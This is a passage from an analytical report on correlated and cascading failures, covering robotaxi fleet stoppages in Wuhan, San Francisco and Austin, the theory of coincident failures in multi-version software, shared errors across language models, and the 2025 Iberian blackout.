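The largest known stoppage of 2026 outside the US happened without a blackout or storm. On the evening of March 31, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the streets of Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the stoppage began at 8:57 p.m. and that the city's fleet had more than 1,000 vehicles, so roughly a tenth of it may have stopped.

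Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers spent up to two hours in cars on overpasses and elevated roads. Police said nobody was hurt, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Those collisions would be secondary failures, with the fleet's breakdown as the primary one.

The help line for passengers also failed. A line that can handle calls from one stopped car may be overwhelmed when a hundred stop at once. A man stuck for nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road, with trucks passing on both sides, filmed his repeated calls to the number on the car's screen. Each call ended automatically, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. He eventually got through on a different number.

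The police explanation, a suspected system failure, is too vague to show whether more remote staff would have helped. If the cars had lost contact with a central computer or shared a software fault, extra staff might not have been able to help. The Wuhan case is therefore weaker evidence about overloaded staff than the San Francisco one, but it does show that a fleet can itself cause a disruption on an otherwise normal evening.

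### What each remedy costs

Waymo responded to the blackout mainly by reducing the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars treat dark signals as likely there and cross more of them without sending a request. In the queue example, halving the 1,400 extra requests would cut demand to 1,700 an hour, well below capacity. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This should work much better than monitoring waiting times, because requests start to rise long before waits do.

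One drawback is that some of the skipped checks would have caught a mistake. If assistants would have corrected one confirmation in 500, a fleet that skips 700 an hour makes between one and two uncorrected mistakes an hour. The net increase in mistakes could be smaller, since assistants make mistakes too. Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A larger drawback is that the remedy covers only the disruption its designers planned for. A blackout marker did not help cars trapped in fireworks crowds seven months later.

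Surge staffing is more general. Keeping up with 2,400 three-minute requests an hour would take at least 120 assistants, 50 more than Waymo had on duty. Employing 50 extra people around the clock at $25 an hour would cost about $11 million a year, or about 50 cents a ride at the more than 400,000 rides a week Waymo was providing in early 2026. The extra staff would usually have nothing to do. Training other employees to step in would be cheaper, but they would have to start quickly, because in the example 300 requests pile up in the first hour.

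Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the March hearing, concluded that Waymo needs a workforce that can expand in emergencies. Participants also discussed paying workers from companies such as DoorDash, a delivery service, to help stalled cars in person, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo described two cheaper measures, more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most serious problems first. Adding remote staff would not help a car that has lost its connection.

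Withdrawing the fleet avoids that problem if the cars leave before the streets jam. On the night of the blackout, Waymo let trips in progress continue so that riders could reach their destinations. This helped riders, since the city's trains were also running a reduced service, but it kept cars on the road while the backlog grew. Cars that leave late also add to the traffic, which may be why reports of incidents peaked after the suspension.

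Two storms in November 2026 show how much the timing of a shutdown matters. Waymo reduced its San Francisco fleet before heavy rain on November 18 and paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). By then one car was blocking a flooded junction, and another had broken down elsewhere. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams. When forecasters predicted more storms and very high tides for the following week, Waymo stopped all Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday, before the worst of the weather.

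Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, and ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) report that the pause had no end date and fell in Thanksgiving week. Waymo serves tens of thousands of riders a day in California, and some of those in the Bay Area will have driven themselves instead. Emptier streets are safer, but if Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, pausing for a storm that turns out to be mild could cause more crashes than it prevents. City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel that week, which makes a pause less harmful. Waymo also had days of warning before the storm, whereas an earthquake would catch the whole fleet on the road.

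When an event comes without warning, the cars need to make more decisions without remote help. For instance, a car that has waited a minute for an answer could cross the junction cautiously or pull over to the curb. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars already seek a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside, when they can't reach an assistant in time. But many of the cars in San Francisco stopped in junctions and traffic lanes.

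Smith thinks such behavior should affect how regulators classify a vehicle. Under SAE's scale of automation, a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. A car that pauses in a live lane until someone answers, when a human driver would not, is arguably only level 3.

Having the car make decisions on board is the hardest remedy to build, and a wrong decision can do more harm than waiting. The Cruise car dragged a woman because its software moved it out of the lane without waiting for advice. A limit on how long the car waits that is sensible at a dark traffic signal could be lethal after a collision, so the software would have to distinguish the two situations in the same conditions that make its judgments uncertain. The car may also have nowhere to pull over if the curb is full or under water. But this is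 the only one of the four remedies that needs no network, spare staff or warning.

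## Why many systems fail at the same moment

A thousand cars that run the same software can make the same wrong decision on the same evening, even if each car makes its own decisions without waiting for a remote assistant. Such correlated failures can come from copies of one model, from different models with the same weakness, or from one event that affects every system.

Copies of a model share all its flaws, which is why Waymo's hand-signal recall covered its whole fleet. Models with different designs can also share a weakness. In the PaniCar study, the same flashing lights more than halved the confidence scores that at least three of four object detectors gave the same car. Even systems with no flaw in common can stop together in a power cut if they all need the same network.

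Replacing one of two stalled cars with a rival company's car would help show why both stalled. If the replacement drives on, the cause was probably the shared software. If it stalls too, restoring the power and the network would show whether the cars stalled because they lost those services or because the scene is difficult for both models.

Copies of the same system do not always fail together, because they rarely receive exactly the same input. Two taxis at a junction see an officer from different angles and at different moments. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes fault-tolerant computers that ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and survived 82% of the failures caused by software. In another experiment the paper cites, researchers gave failed programs a slightly different input, and the programs failed again between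 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. If one taxi stalls because of an accident of timing, another with the same software may therefore keep going, but a model that cannot interpret an officer's gesture will probably fail from most angles.

### Why separately built systems fail together

The main theory of correlated failure comes from software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs and the failures are independent, any two versions both fail on only 1 in a million.

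Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that failures are usually not independent, even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the chance that an independently built version fails on it. On that one input, two versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

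P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared mean. The variance is never negative, and is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare the versions to two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 in one condition and 0.6 in another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected under independence, although neither coin affects the other.

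The gap can be far larger when a few inputs are much harder than the rest. Suppose θ is 0.0001 in ordinary conditions and 0.2 in disrupted scenes, which make up 0.1% of inputs. Then

mean of θ = 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0003

mean of θ² = 0.999 × 0.0001² + 0.001 × 0.2² ≈ 0.00004

If the two versions failed independently, both would fail together at a rate of 0.0003², or about 0.00000009. The true rate is about 445 times as high. Disrupted scenes account for two-thirds of each version's failures and almost all of the joint failures, with only about 1 in 4,000 joint failures happening elsewhere.

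Independent development can stop one team from copying another's mistake, but it doesn't remove the variance, because a dark junction is still hard for both teams' software. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. In this example, each version fails on 0.03% of all inputs, but on 13% of the inputs that the other fails on.

When two identical copies receive the same input, both fail whenever one does. This happens on 0.03% of inputs, which is 7.5 times as often as separately built versions fail together and more than 3,300 times as often as the copies would fail together if their failures were independent.

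The figure of 445 depends heavily on how much harder disrupted scenes are. If R is the failure ratio and q is the share of inputs that are disrupted, then

joint failures relative to independence = (1 − q + qR²) / (1 + q(R − 1))²

R is 2,000 in the example. With R at 50 and the same q, joint failures would be about three times as common as independence predicts. With R at 5, the rough human figure for crashes in queues, they would exceed that prediction by less than 2%. Differences in difficulty therefore increase joint failures much more for systems that are excellent in ordinary conditions and poor in disrupted ones than for systems that are mediocre in both.

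Voting does not solve the problem. In the example, taking the majority result of three versions cuts the failure rate from 20% to about 10% in disrupted scenes, and from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100 million in ordinary conditions. Both rates fall, but the ratio between them rises from 2,000 to about 3.5 million, because voting works best where failures were already rare. If θ were 0.6 in disrupted scenes, the vote would fail about 65% of the time there, more often than a single version would.

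Eckhardt and Lee ran similar calculations with a range of difficulties they considered reasonable. A majority vote among five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold, but the reduction would have been more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions had failed independently.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program separately. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

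Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some programs failed together because their programmers had made the same mistake. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not always true when a computer rounds its results. More than one programmer overlooked a way that three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. The shared failures also did not come from one university's teaching, since programs from both universities failed on the same tests.

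The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not hold for other programs. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the average group of three voting versions was still ten times as reliable as the average single version, although some groups were less reliable than the best single versions.

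### Building differences in on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, offered a more hopeful theory. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same development process. If a project requires teams to use different methods, A and B, an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. The formula becomes

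P(both fail) = mean of θA × mean of θB + covariance of θA and θB

A covariance is positive if the two difficulties tend to be high on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when one difficulty tends to be high where the other is low. Deliberately different versions could therefore, in theory, fail together less often than versions that fail independently.

Suppose half of the disrupted scenes in the earlier example involve glare and the other half smoke. Type A systems fail in 39% of the glare scenes and 1% of the smoke scenes, while type B systems do the reverse. Each type still fails in 20% of disrupted scenes overall. Two separately built type A systems would both fail in 7.6% of disrupted scenes, but a type A system and a type B system would both fail in only 0.39%.

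That is a large improvement, but joint failures are still about 43 times as common over all inputs as would be expected under independence. Glare and smoke are both harder than an ordinary street, so the covariance remains positive. To make it negative, system B would have to do well in most of the conditions where A does badly, but disruption tends to make many things worse at once.

According to the 2001 review, Littlewood and Miller looked for negative covariance in data from two experiments. They found it in one, which the review calls "rather a contrived one", but the covariance in the Knight–Leveson data was positive. The review also warns against choosing a method only because it is different. If method B produces much less reliable versions than method A, a pair with one version from each can fail together more often than two versions built with A.

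### Shared errors across AI models

Modern AI models have more in common than the students' programs did. Companies often train them on overlapping data, and some build their products on the same base model, so it is generous to assume that they are developed independently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different architectures, which suggests that better models may be converging on the same mistakes.

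This agreement rate measures something slightly different from θ. The difficulty model concerns how often two systems fail on the same input, while Kim and colleagues measured how often two systems give the same answer when both fail. Matching wrong answers matter most when one model checks another or when several vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the right answer often lost the vote because the models that failed tended to choose the same wrong option.

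In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail together on only 2.3%. Pairwise correlations can therefore understate how often a large group fails together. The 5.2% estimate is based on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

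Some high correlations between models' errors are less worrying than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. But part of any forecasting error comes from the event itself, and models forecasting the same event share that part. If two forecasters both give a 50% chance to every toss of a fair coin, their errors match perfectly although neither has made a mistake.

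Buying models from different companies seems to help, but perhaps not much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how often pairs of models both accept the same false claim, mostly by reading the models' internal activity. With one method of reading it, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another method, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

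That result may not hold for systems that rarely fail. The figures from Gorbett and colleagues imply that a typical model accepted about a fifth of the false claims, so two models would often accept the same one by chance. When each system fails on only 0.03% of inputs, almost all joint failures come from correlation, and lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would prevent more than a quarter of them. Even a correlation that sounds small can be dangerous when failures are rare. It is only 0.13 in the example with 445 times as many joint failures.

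A more selective approach, similar to Littlewood and Miller's advice, is to choose models that differ from one another. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models compose text by testing how well a file-compression program could shrink their responses together. Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability. The gain is modest, but the method needs no access to a model's code or training data.

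People also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, but perhaps less than AI systems do. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that the errors of sixteen image-recognition networks coincided more than those of human observers. Those networks are old and all learned from the same image collection, but if the pattern holds for driving, robotaxis on a street would be more likely to fail together than human drivers with the same average failure rate.

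### The missing measurement

No study seems to have measured whether the errors of AI systems become more correlated in disrupted scenes. The closest evidence comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), which tested networks on altered images such as silhouettes. Retraining a network on artificially restyled pictures usually reduced the errors it shared with other networks more than switching to a different architecture did. This suggests that two companies' systems may make similar errors if their training data is similar, even if their software is quite different. But a silhouette of a single object is much simpler than a crash site, so the finding may not apply there.

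Studies of average accuracy can't show whether models fail on the same inputs. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that image models with higher accuracy in ordinary conditions usually also have higher accuracy in changed ones. But two models that each fail on 20% of the changed images could fail on the same images or on entirely different ones.

Applying the difficulty model to robotaxis or hospital software is therefore an inference, though part of it is secure. If disruption makes every company's system more likely to fail, their failures will cluster in disrupted scenes even if the systems have nothing else in common. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to machine parts that wear out independently but are under the same stress. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has published θ for disrupted scenes. It is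 also unclear whether every company's system fails in the same scenes or each fails in different ones.

To find out, researchers could run several companies' systems on the same scenes and count joint failures separately for ordinary and disrupted conditions. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) offers a suitable measure for object detection, which is one part of the driving task. The measure is the share of objects in each image that every detector gets wrong, since no vote among the detectors can correct those errors. Nagao and Machida have tried it on a simulated vehicle.

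### Why the average is not enough

A city or hospital keeps some staff and equipment in reserve, so the harm from failures depends on how many happen at once. If the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout had been spread over a year, they would have averaged about four a day, and the city would probably have coped.

Suppose a hospital has 20 wards, each with an AI monitor that warns of deteriorating patients. Each monitor fails on 1% of days, and a spare nurse must then watch the ward instead. The hospital has two spare nurses. If the monitors fail independently, three or more fail on about one day in 1,000, and on most of those days only one ward goes without cover. If all 20 are copies that fail together, 18 wards go without cover on three or four days a year. In both cases, the hospital averages one failed monitor every five days.

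Correlated failures are sometimes less harmful than independent ones. At least one monitor fails on 18% of days if the monitors fail independently, but on only 1% of days if they always fail together. The hospital would be better off with monitors that fail together if it had no spare nurses and one unwatched ward did almost as much harm as 20.

Economists and computer scientists study a similar problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model. Much of this research is about hiring. One employer's mistaken rejection does limited harm if other employers judge the applicant differently, but a shared model can lead every employer to reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared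 with an expected 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently.

Some of those applicants may have been poor matches, since all the employers in the simulation were filling the same job. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg, who argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people find jobs as without it and those who receive several offers can choose between them. Wards and junctions don't benefit in this way, because a second working monitor on one ward doesn't help a ward that has none.

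Buying from two suppliers can help, but how much depends on the size of the reserve. Suppose the hospital splits its wards equally between two suppliers, each of whose monitors all fail together on 1% of days. With two spare nurses, the hospital is overwhelmed on almost 2% of days instead of 1%, although fewer wards are affected each time. With ten spare nurses, it is overwhelmed only when both suppliers' monitors fail on the same day. If the failures are independent, that happens about once in 27 years. If one supplier's monitors fail on 13% of the days when the other's do, as in the difficulty example, it happens about once in two years.

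## How failures spread, and when AI systems add to them

A failure spreads when it causes another one, as when a stalled driverless taxi blocks a lane and an ambulance gets stuck behind it. If two taxis stall in the same glare, their failures share a cause, but neither has spread to the other. Disaster researchers have mostly studied such spread in power grids, telephone networks and other infrastructure. Their work helps answer whether adding AI to a city makes a disruption spread further.

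### Why falling dominoes are a poor picture

In 2015, Pescaroli and Alexander, two disaster researchers at University College London, objected to the common comparison of a chain of failures to a row of falling dominoes. They defined cascading disasters as extreme events whose effects grow over time and produce unexpected secondary events. These secondary events tend to be "at least as serious as the original event" and to make the disaster last much longer, according to the definition as reproduced in CIPedia's *Cascading Disasters*.

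Pescaroli and Alexander argue that the outcome of a cascade depends more on weaknesses that already existed than on the initial failure. Under their definition of cascading effects, given in CIPedia's *Cascading Effect*, even a minor hazard can have wide consequences if vulnerabilities are widespread or nobody has dealt with them. This differs from a row of dominoes, where each piece knocks over one other of about the same size and the first push explains everything that follows.

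*What are cascading disasters?* (Alexander and Pescaroli, 2019) uses the term "escalation points" for places where several weaknesses overlap, so that a failure there can do more harm than the event that set it off. One example is British hospitals, which must keep generators and 11 days' supply of diesel. Few test their generators adequately, and many maintain them poorly. If the generator doesn't start, a power cut that would have been a nuisance becomes an emergency.

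Their best-known example is the Japanese disaster of March 2011. The earthquake itself killed about 100 people, while the tsunami it caused killed at least 19,360 and led to a nuclear accident at Fukushima that may take half a century to clean up. The death tolls show that a secondary event can be far worse than its trigger. They are weaker evidence that existing vulnerabilities matter more than the hazard, because the tsunami was itself an enormous hazard. The nuclear accident is better evidence for that claim, since stronger flood defenses might have prevented it.

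By this standard, few secondary failures involving robotaxis are part of a cascading disaster. If a stalled car delays an ambulance by four minutes after a minor crash, the delay is at most a cascading effect. But the argument about existing weaknesses also applies to small events.

### How one system depends on another

Finding those weaknesses in advance requires working out which systems depend on which others. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly proposed four kinds of dependency in a 2001 paper, and Penn State World Campus reproduces their definitions and examples. The robotaxi examples in this table are this report's own.

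| Dependency | What links the systems | Example from 2001 | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | One needs the other's material output | A railway and a coal-fired power plant supply each other | Cars need the grid to charge |
| Cyber | One needs information from the other | Computers control a power grid | Cars need a mobile network to reach remote assistants |
| Geographic | One local event can damage both | A power line and a fiber-optic cable hang under the same bridge | A flood closes a road and the charging depot beside it |
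| Logical | Any other link, often through human decisions | Cheap gasoline brings more vacationers onto the highways | Drivers avoid a blocked street and jam the next one |

A robotaxi fleet can create new dependencies in a city. A mobile-network failure does not stop human drivers at a junction, but it can stop robotaxis that are waiting for remote advice. Problems on the road can also hinder the response to a power failure, so roads and the power supply can come to depend on each other. During the San Francisco blackout, a single Waymo car got in the way of firefighters at the burning substation, probably delaying them only briefly.

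Rinaldi and colleagues distinguished three ways failures in different systems can be related, which *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) summarizes. In a cascading failure, a disruption in one system causes a failure in another, as when a power cut leaves robotaxis stuck at dark traffic lights. In an escalating failure, one disruption worsens a separate one or slows recovery from it, as when a stuck robotaxi delays an ambulance on its way to an unrelated heart attack. In a common-cause failure, one event disrupts several systems at once, as when a storm floods streets and brings down power lines.

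The distinction affects which remedy to choose. Batteries in traffic signals would keep them working during a power cut, but wouldn't help if a flood had also closed the junction.

Stergiopoulos and colleagues describe a 2004 accident in Rome that combined several kinds of dependency. A broken cooling-water pipe flooded a major telecommunications site and knocked out its main power supply. The same water reached both backups, stopping the generators from starting and damaging the batteries. Fiumicino airport had to close check-in. Banks and post offices had delays, and the local electricity company lost remote monitoring and control of its network.

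Most such chains are short. Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite statistics compiled from media reports, in which failures rarely reached infrastructure four or five steps from the origin. Their own method suggests why, because it multiplies the probabilities along the chain:

chance of reaching step n = L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is the chance that a failure passes from one step to the next. If every L is 50%, a failure reaches the fifth step only about 3% of the time. Journalists may also miss distant effects, which are harder to trace. Even a short chain can affect many sectors, because electricity and telecommunications directly supply almost all the others.

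### When two networks need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models how mutual dependence could produce much longer chains of failures. The model has a network of power stations and a network of the computers that control them. Each power station is randomly paired with one computer, and each needs the other to keep working. Each also needs a connection to the main cluster of its own network.

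Suppose an accident destroys some of the power stations. Their computers stop, and so do any surviving stations that the accident has cut off from the main cluster. The computers paired with those stations then stop. This cuts off other computers, which stops more stations. The process continues until no more stations or computers fail.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node before it, and S the share still working at the end. If the links are random, the result for one network alone is

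S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

and for two that depend on each other it is

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The expression in parentheses is the chance that a node has at least one link to the main cluster. The second equation squares it because both members of a pair need such a link.

The square changes how the system fails. If nodes have four links on average, a single network shrinks gradually as it loses nodes and keeps a main cluster until 75% of them are gone. The paired networks collapse suddenly when the initial loss reaches just under 39%. An initial loss of 38% leaves about 37% of the pairs working, while a loss of 39% leaves essentially none. A single network that lost 39% of its nodes would still have about 54% working.

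A single network with a few highly connected hubs usually withstands random damage well. Hubs offer less protection in the paired model, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail when that partner fails.

Real infrastructure differs from this model. A power station can often run for a while without its control computer, a telephone mast may have a battery, and engineers don't connect systems at random. The model also leaves out overloads, in which power from a failed line shifts to other lines and pushes them past their limits. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) compared a simple model of spreading failures with a more realistic model of a power grid, and found the grid model much more vulnerable.

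Korkali and colleagues argue, however, that more coupling between networks can lower the risk of a cascade. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) reports that a moderate number of connections between two networks reduced the largest cascades but increased the number of small ones. The Buldyrev model is therefore good evidence that mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into a sudden collapse, but its 39% figure is not a reliable way to predict when a real city would fail.

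### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

The blackout of April 28, 2025, in Spain and Portugal is an unusually well-documented cascade. It cut power to nearly 60 million people, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from UKERC, Britain's energy research center. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

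ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had a panel of 49 experts investigate the blackout. Its report, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. AI had no known part in it, but the case is relevant here because many of the actions that spread the failure were meant to protect equipment or steady the grid.

The main problem was high voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Voltage tends to rise when power lines carry less electricity.

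Just after noon, power and voltage on the grid began to swing. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, an account of the ENTSO-E expert panel's earlier factual report, describes how operators reduced exports from Spain to France, connected more lines in southern Spain and changed the settings of a direct-current link. The swings died down, but these measures also raised the voltage. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors when the swings pushed the voltage too low, and they had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

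At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation. Its protection had detected high voltage on the generators' side, although the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's limit of 435. The generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the grid's voltage.

Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and about a second after that, 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces. As generators disconnected, the grid lost more of its ability to absorb reactive power, and the voltage rose further for those that remained. There was little margin between permitted voltages and those that triggered disconnections. Meyer-Tien notes that generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, right at the top of the permitted range.

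By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronization with the rest of the European grid. Automatic systems cut off customers, the standard response to too little generation. But this does not lower high voltage, and it may have raised it by reducing the load on the lines. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the transformer in Granada did.

The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference value for only 16 seconds. European rules for classifying incidents count a surge as a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so this one did not qualify, according to a chapter of the final report reprinted in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

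Part of this account is inferred from timing. According to Modern Power Systems, the factual report gave no known reason for the disconnections in Badajoz or for most of those that followed within two seconds. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, the engineer Miguel de Simón Martín says the panel could not obtain some of the data because plant owners said they did not record such events.

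Still, the case supports Pescaroli and Alexander's argument. The 355 megawatts lost at Granada were about 7% of Spain's peak power exports that morning, and the grid should have survived their loss. It led to a blackout because of existing weaknesses, including narrow voltage margins, slow manual controls and power plants that did not regulate voltage as the grid needed. The image of falling dominoes is incomplete, though, because each generator that disconnected put more strain on all the others at once, not only on the next one.

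### When a safe stop blocks the road

A robotaxi that stops when it is uncertain is in some ways like a generator that disconnects to protect itself. Stopping lowers the risk of a collision but may leave other people with a harder problem. Tandon and colleagues explain that the minimal risk condition is based on the idea that a vehicle that moves less has fewer chances to hit something, but they point out that this assumes the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

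That assumption failed in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. After a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in the hospital, a robotaxi stopped in the middle of the road near the scene and obstructed an ambulance. It stayed there until first responders steered it away. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of a CNN investigation, reports that city leaders said Waymo cars obstructed the response to the shooting.

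Tandon and colleagues list the Austin case as a failure of perception and planning, but their source is a news report, which can't show what the software detected. The car may have missed the ambulance, or it may have recognized it and found no permitted way to clear the lane. Neither the paper nor the news report describes any harm to a patient from the delay.

The harm that a stop can be expected to do to others depends heavily on where it happens:

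expected harm = chance that someone urgently needs the lane × minutes lost × harm per minute

If a car blocks a lane for three minutes on an ordinary street, the chance that an ambulance needs the lane during that time might be 1 in 10,000. Next to a mass shooting, it might be 1 in 2, so the same stop would do 5,000 times as much expected harm. Moving is also riskier near an emergency, because people may be running or lying in the road. But if slowly clearing the lane is 50 times as risky there as on an ordinary street, the case for moving is still much stronger than usual. Software that considers only its own risk of a collision would instead become more inclined to stop.

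But moving is not always better than staying still. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman because it moved when it should not have. A car needs to detect whether anyone is in its path and whether it is blocking anyone else. Tandon and colleagues suggest that vehicles should plan how to keep a corridor open for emergency crews and give those crews a way to communicate with them. Tandon and colleagues also list a food-delivery robot that blocked a fire truck in 2025.

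Automated vehicles can also spread disruption by taking up emergency workers' time, even when they block no one. Maxwell reports that San Francisco officers often have to help with stalled robotaxis. Waymo's staff have also asked for welfare checks on passengers who did not get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep. A human taxi driver could usually have woken them. Waymo told CNN that it had cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half, and that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

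### Fewer crashes, wider disruption

Robotaxis may spread disruption further than human drivers do and still leave a city better off if they cause far fewer crashes. Waymo's reported rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is about 83% below the human benchmark.

The formula for chains of crashes, B/(1 − n), gives a rough estimate of the net effect, where B is the number of primary events and n is the average number of further events each event directly triggers. In a hypothetical example, human drivers cause 100 primary events and n is 0.10, for a total of about 111 events. Automated vehicles cause only 20 primary events but n is 0.30, for a total of about 29, which is 74% lower. Secondary events also fall slightly, from about 11 to 9, even though each event triggers three times as many others.

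No company or regulator seems to have published a branching ratio for automated vehicles, so the 0.30 could be far off. But in this example the ratio would have to reach 0.82 before the total returned to 111. Above that, the total climbs quickly, to 400 at 0.95. A ratio that high seems unlikely for isolated crashes on ordinary days, since most stopped cars do not cause another failure.

Automated vehicles compare less favorably once the count includes emergencies that better driving cannot prevent, such as shootings, floods and substation fires. Suppose the city also has 50 of these, and they trigger further failures at the same rates. The total then falls from 167 to 100, a reduction of only 40%. With 300 of them, it rises slightly, from 444 to 457. Automated vehicles would still prevent 80 crashes, but the extra disruption they added would cause more than 80 further failures.

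A count also gives a dented bumper the same weight as a delayed ambulance.

The branching ratio can also change as an event grows. If a few robotaxis stop in a city, traffic can go around them, and each stop might cause 0.3 more on average. If 100 stop in the same district, the remaining routes start to jam, and each stop might cause 1.1 more. Those 100 stops would then lead to 110 more, then 121, until no cars were left to stop or someone cleared the streets. The formula doesn't give a meaningful total when the ratio is above 1. Something similar happened in Spain, where each disconnection made the next more likely.

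An average can also hide a few very large events. Suppose 999 of 1,000 primary events trigger 0.1 further failures each, and the remaining one stops 200 cars. The average is still about 0.30, the same as in the reassuring example. Real events can be this uneven. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 case in which around ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. Two years later, the city's blackout led to 1,593 long stops.

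Automated vehicles could also reduce the spread of some failures. They aren't distracted by a wreck, so they may be less likely than human drivers to hit the car ahead. A car that finds a closed street can also alert the rest of its fleet. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on the San Francisco blackout, told CNN that robotaxis replace one set of transportation problems with another.

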